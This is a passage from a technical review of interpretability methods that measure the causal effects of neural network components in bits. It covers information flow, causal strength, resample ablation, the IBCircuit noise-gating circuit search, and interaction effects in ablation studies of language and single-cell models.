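Targeted ablation did more damage than the controls for all four tasks and all three SAEs, although for copying in one SAE it lowered accuracy by only 4.3 points. Ranking features by mutual information with the answer would probably have missed these features. A feature that fires on 90% of prompts has at most 0.47 bits of entropy when treated as on or off, and one that always fires has zero, like the constant threshold. These features would score well only against a different label, such as whether the prompt belongs to the task. Because they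 are almost always on, mean ablation might do much less damage than zeroing them.

Even features with a large effect can be hard to use for steering. Hoang and colleagues removed one feature at a time in many contexts and compared how the output scores changed. The changes from removing a given feature seldom pointed in a single direction. For features tied to facts, such as a city's country, the changes more often stayed within a few directions. For the features selected in the table, the changes were mostly scattered, as one would expect if a feature helps the model copy whichever word the prompt supplies. Removing such a feature lowers the score of a different word each time, so no fixed change to the scores can reproduce its effect.

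## Information measured under intervention

In recordings, a component and the output can have high mutual information just because both depend on the input. If a researcher sets the component to a random value unrelated to the input, any information that value shares with the output must come from the component's effect. Several measures use this idea. Computing them requires changing the network, so they are not dependence scores, but they express causal effects in bits and can be compared directly with mutual information.

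### Setting a component at random

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, call the resulting quantity information flow. Let p(o | do(a)) be the probability of output o when a researcher sets component A to the value a. The flow from A to the output O is

I(A → O) = Σ p(a) p(o | do(a)) log₂ [p(o | do(a)) / p*(o)]

where the sum runs over all values of A and O, p(a) is the usual frequency of the value a, and p*(o) is the average of p(o | do(a)) over those values. The copy of Y that nothing uses has one bit of mutual information with the output but zero flow, because setting it changes nothing.

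An XOR input A also has zero flow, because the output is 1 half of the time whichever value A is set to. To detect A's effect, the researcher also has to fix the other input, B, compute the flow from A for each value of B, and average the results, which gives one bit.

Fixing other components can distinguish networks that produce identical recordings. In an example from Ay and Polani, X and Y both copy one fair bit. In the first network, Z copies X. In the second, Z copies X when X and Y agree and is random when they differ, which never happens in normal use. With Y fixed, the information flow from X to Z is 1 bit in the first network and 0.31 bits in the second. Ay and Polani also prove that a positive flow guarantees a path from source to target that avoids the fixed components, so an exact calculation cannot give a false positive.

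Choosing what to fix is difficult in practice. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) explains that measuring direct flow requires fixing all other sources, or at least enough to block every indirect path. A large network has far too many combinations of values to try. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) adds that flow is measured in a disturbed system, so it is unclear how much it reveals about the undisturbed one. Flows also don't necessarily add up the way mutual information does. The two OR copies together have a flow of 1 bit, but the first alone has 0.31 bits and the second, with the first fixed, has 0.5 bits.

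### Cutting a connection

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, intervene on a connection instead of a component. They cut the connection from X to O and feed the open end an independent random value x′, drawn with X's usual frequencies. All the other inputs to O, here called Z, stay as they were. The causal strength of the connection is

strength(X → O) = average of D( p(o | x, z) ‖ Σ p(x′) p(o | x′, z) )

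where the average is over the values of x and z that occur together in normal use. Their illustration is a vaccine that older people request more often but that protects them less well. Cutting the connection between wanting the vaccine and getting it amounts to giving out the same number of doses at random.

For an OR copy, the calculation has two cases. If Y is 1, the other copy keeps the output on whatever arrives through the cut connection, so the divergence is zero. If Y is 0, the output is now correct only half of the time, and the divergence is log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit. The average is 0.5 bits. These are the values in bits for the four toy circuits:

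| Component | Mutual information with the output | Flow, nothing else fixed | Flow, other component fixed | Causal strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR copy | 1 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| XOR input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy of Y that nothing uses | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Causal strength gives a sensible answer for the first three without requiring the researcher to choose what to fix. It misses the constant threshold, because a random draw from a constant is the same constant. Channel capacity is the most information that X could send through the connection under any distribution of its values. If a researcher may set the threshold unit to 0 or 1, its capacity is 0.32 bits. Janzing and colleagues discuss capacity but prefer to start from mutual information, because it reflects the changes that actually occur, while capacity can depend on values that are rare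 in the data. Capacity may be more relevant to someone who plans to steer a component to unusual values.

Causal strength splits into a part that recordings can supply and a part that they can't:

strength(X → O) = I(X; O | Z) + D( p(o | z) ‖ Σ p(x′) p(o | x′, z) )

If X and Z are independent, as the XOR inputs are, the second term is zero and recordings are enough to calculate the causal strength. For the OR copies, the first term is zero and the second is the full 0.5 bits. Trained networks resemble the OR copies in this respect. If Z is the network's input, a component's activity is a function of Z, so the first term is always zero and the second equals the causal strength. Calculating it requires an experiment, because it depends on combinations of input and activity that never occur in recordings.

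*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) cautions that causal strengths do not measure contributions to the output, and that Janzing and colleagues never intended them to. For example, the two inputs to an XOR each have a strength of 1 bit, although the output has only 1 bit of entropy. Connections can also have a joint strength when each has none alone. If the output is the majority vote of three copies of Y, each connection has zero strength because the other two copies outvote any replacement. Cutting two connections at once and feeding each an independent value gives a strength of 0.42 bits.

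### The link with resample ablation

Suppose we treat everything after a component as a single function of the network's input and the component's activity. Cutting the connection then means replacing the activity with its value on a random other input, which is resample ablation. Let P be the model's normal prediction (its probabilities for the next token, say) and Q its prediction after one such replacement. A researcher can average in two ways:

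causal strength = average over inputs of D(P ‖ average of Q over replacements)

mean resample damage = average over inputs and replacements of D(P ‖ Q)

Causal strength can never exceed mean damage, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Suppose a model normally gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, and a random replacement leaves this unchanged half the time and lowers it to 0.1 the other half. The average prediction after replacement is 0.5, and the divergence between the normal prediction and this average gives a causal strength of 0.53 bits. The divergences for the two outcomes taken separately are 0 and 2.54 bits, so the mean damage is 1.27 bits.

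The gap can be much larger. In the toy circuits, a wrong answer has infinite divergence because the intact circuit is always certain. Causal strength stays finite because the random draws include the original value with its usual frequency p(x). The average prediction therefore gives each outcome at least p(x) times its normal probability, so the divergence is at most log₂(1 / p(x)), and a component's causal strength cannot exceed its entropy. Mean damage is still the better measure of how badly a typical replacement disrupts the model.

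Both quantities improve on a dependence score because they are zero for a component that nothing uses and positive for an XOR input. They register any change in the prediction, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a particular right and wrong answer. For language models, they also avoid most of the estimation problems that affect mutual information, because the model outputs probabilities directly.

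Estimating causal strength takes more runs than estimating mean damage. For 1,000 attention heads and 10,000 prompts, one replacement per head and prompt takes ten million runs, the same as ablating each head separately. That is enough for an unbiased estimate of the mean damage. Causal strength needs several replacements per prompt because the averaging comes before the logarithm, and using too few makes the estimate too high. In the example above, the estimate would average 1.27 bits with one replacement and 0.90 with two, against a true value of 0.53. Ten replacements per head and prompt would take 100 million runs.

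### Finding a circuit by adding noise

Instead of intervening on each component in turn, a researcher can disturb all of them at once and learn how much disturbance each one tolerates. Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, do this with an objective called the information bottleneck. Let G be the full model's activity, C a noisy version of it, and Y the model's output. They look for the noise that minimises

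−I(Y; C) + β × I(G; C)

The first term rewards keeping information about the output, the second penalises keeping information from the full model, and β sets the balance between them.

1. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each component's activity over a batch of inputs.
2. Give each component a gate λ between 0 and 1, and replace its activity h with λh + (1 − λ)ε, where ε is random noise from a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation.
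3. Run the model with all the gates in place and compare its prediction with the normal one.
4. Adjust all the gates together by gradient descent, so that the prediction stays close to normal while as little information as possible passes through the gates.
5. Keep the components with the largest λ as the circuit, up to a chosen number.

The components are attention heads. A second version gives a gate to each connection between heads, feedforward blocks and embeddings instead.

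Neither information term can be computed exactly, so Bian and colleagues replace each with a bound. For the first they use

I(Y; C) ≥ −average of [D(y ‖ y_C) + H(y)]

where y is the normal prediction and y_C is the prediction with noise. H(y) doesn't depend on the gates, so raising the bound means reducing the divergence between the two predictions. The right-hand side is never positive, while mutual information is never negative, so the bound can guide the search but says nothing about the amount of information in the circuit.

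For the second term, they use the divergence between the noisy activity and pure noise, which is an upper bound on the information that gets through. For a single component it works out, in nats, as

−ln(1 − λ) + ½ [(1 − λ)² + λ²(h − μ)²/σ² − 1]

This is zero when the gate is closed and grows without limit as the gate opens. Its average over inputs is 0.64 bits at λ = 0.5 and 3.19 bits at λ = 0.9.

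Although the objective consists of mutual information, the method is interventional. The noise overwrites real activity, the rest of the network runs on the result, and the gates respond to the change in output. If nothing in the network uses a copy of Y, its gate would close, because noise there doesn't affect the output. Both XOR inputs would keep open gates if β is small enough, because noise in either one corrupts the output. A constant unit has a standard deviation of zero, so the noise equals its normal value and the method can't detect the unit.

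Bian and colleagues tested the method mainly on GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task and the Greater-Than task. In Greater-Than, the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should choose a number above 41. For heads, they compared the method with attribution patching, subnetwork probing (which learns a mask by gradient descent) and ACDC, which removes connections one after another and measures the effect. For connections, they compared it with ACDC and a version of attribution patching. To score a circuit, they replaced everything outside it with activity from altered prompts.

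On the indirect-object task, the method recovered the heads of the previously known circuit better than the baselines. Its small circuits also favored the right name over the wrong one by a larger margin. With more than 90 heads, other methods gave larger margins, though its own stayed at about 4. On Greater-Than, it was worse than ACDC at recovering the known heads. Its circuits were also less faithful than ACDC's when they were small, and about equally faithful above 70 heads. For connections, it outperformed both baselines on both tasks. On Greater-Than, even very sparse circuits gave valid years over 50 percentage points more probability than invalid ones, with a KL divergence from the full model below 0.15. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, it produced larger margins than attribution patching on the indirect-object task when the circuit kept 30,000 to 70,000 of 2.2 million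 connections.

It is less clear how much of this success comes from information theory. On the indirect-object task, removing the information penalty made the recovered circuit only slightly worse, while training with the penalty alone made it much worse. The circuit's quality there therefore depended mostly on the comparison of predictions, which many circuit searches use without mentioning mutual information. The penalty mattered more on Greater-Than, where replacing it with a simpler penalty on open gates gave clearly worse circuits, except for circuits with fewer than 20 heads. The search needs no altered prompts, although Bian and colleagues used them to evaluate the circuits.

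### When effects don't add up

IBCircuit disturbs components together because their joint effect can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Researchers sometimes call this difference synergy too:

interaction(A, B) = effect of ablating both − (effect of ablating A + effect of ablating B)

Here an effect is a loss of performance. This is a different quantity from statistical synergy, which describes how recorded activity relates to the answer. The toy circuits show how the two compare, with losses in percentage points of accuracy:

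| Circuit | O-information with Y | Loss from zeroing one | Loss from zeroing both | Interaction, zeroing | Interaction, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of Y joined by OR | +1 bit | 0 | 50 | +50 | 0 |
| Copies of Y joined by AND | +1 bit | 50 | 50 | −50 | 0 |
| Independent bits whose XOR is Y | −1 bit | 50 | 50 | −50 | −50 |
| Copies of Y that nothing uses | +1 bit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

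With zeroing, the redundant OR pair has a positive interaction and the synergistic XOR pair has a negative one, so calling a positive interaction synergy mislabels both pairs. The labels are correct if the researcher instead starts with both components ablated and measures the gain from restoring them, because this always reverses the interaction's sign without changing its magnitude.

Even then, the interaction and O-information agree for OR and XOR but not for AND. Only the interaction can distinguish AND from OR. Agreement also depends on the kind of ablation, since resampling gives no interaction for the OR pair.

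Whether two components interact also depends on the scale used to measure their effects. Suppose a model's margin for the right answer is 3, and two components each add 2 to it. Removing one leaves a margin of 1 and removing both leaves −1, so the effects on the margin add up exactly. But the same components have a large interaction when the measure is accuracy, because removing either one alone leaves the answer right, while removing both makes it wrong.

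*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports that ablating SAE features together nearly always had a smaller effect than the sum of their single effects. The model was Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov zeroed features from layer 5 singly, in pairs and in threes, and measured the change in features at layer 17 across 200 cells. The joint effect was about 0.74 times the sum of the single effects for pairs and about 0.59 times for the eight triplets. Of 5,000 cases in which a triplet affected a later feature, the joint effect was smaller than the sum in 94.1% and larger in 0.14%.

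Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy deepens as groups grow, but part of the ratio's fall from 0.74 for pairs to 0.59 for triplets would occur even if the third feature added as much as the second. If each feature alone has an effect of 1, a pair has an effect of 1.48, so the second feature adds 0.48. If the third also added 0.48, the ratio would be 0.65. Seven of the eight triplets each came from a single biological pathway, so they may not represent the model's features in general.

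Interpreting the results as redundancy is a bigger problem. Kendiukhov takes the near absence of larger-than-expected effects as evidence that the model has no logical gates that need several features at once, but an AND gate would produce smaller-than-expected effects. Zeroing any one of its inputs turns it off, so zeroing the others adds nothing, and the ratio is 0.5 for two inputs and 0.33 for three. The results could therefore reflect either overlapping features or features that a later one needs together. Restoring the features one at a time would help distinguish these cases.

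The same question arises for attention heads and neurons in Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026), *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, a study of six language models trained further on medical text. The researchers first identified "anchors", feedforward neurons whose output weights had an unusually large effect on the margin between the right answer and the strongest wrong one. They then ablated heads alone, anchors alone, and both together. In AlphaMed-8B, the margin fell by 5.557 without the heads, 2.071 without the anchors and 5.822 without either:

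interaction = 5.822 − (5.557 + 2.071) = −1.806

In the other five models, the interaction was between −0.36 and +0.25. Shreyas and colleagues interpret only the AlphaMed-8B result, which they describe as redundancy between heads and anchors. They caution that each value comes from a single measurement, with no replication or significance test. They also report the interaction as a share of the expected sum, but warn against comparing these shares because some sums are close to zero. One model's share is 0.68 because its interaction of 0.122 is divided by an expected sum of only 0.180.

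A negative interaction can also arise when one component supplies the other's input. If a head affects the output only through one neuron, removing either component eliminates the same contribution, and removing both has no further effect. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) analyses a similar dependence between a head and the feedforward block of its own layer. The block takes the head's output as part of its input, so ablating the head generally changes the block's output too, and treating the two contributions as independent gives the wrong prediction. In AlphaMed-8B, measuring how much the anchors' activity changes after ablating the heads would show whether the heads drive the anchors. If the activity hardly changes, overlap between the heads and anchors becomes a more likely explanation.
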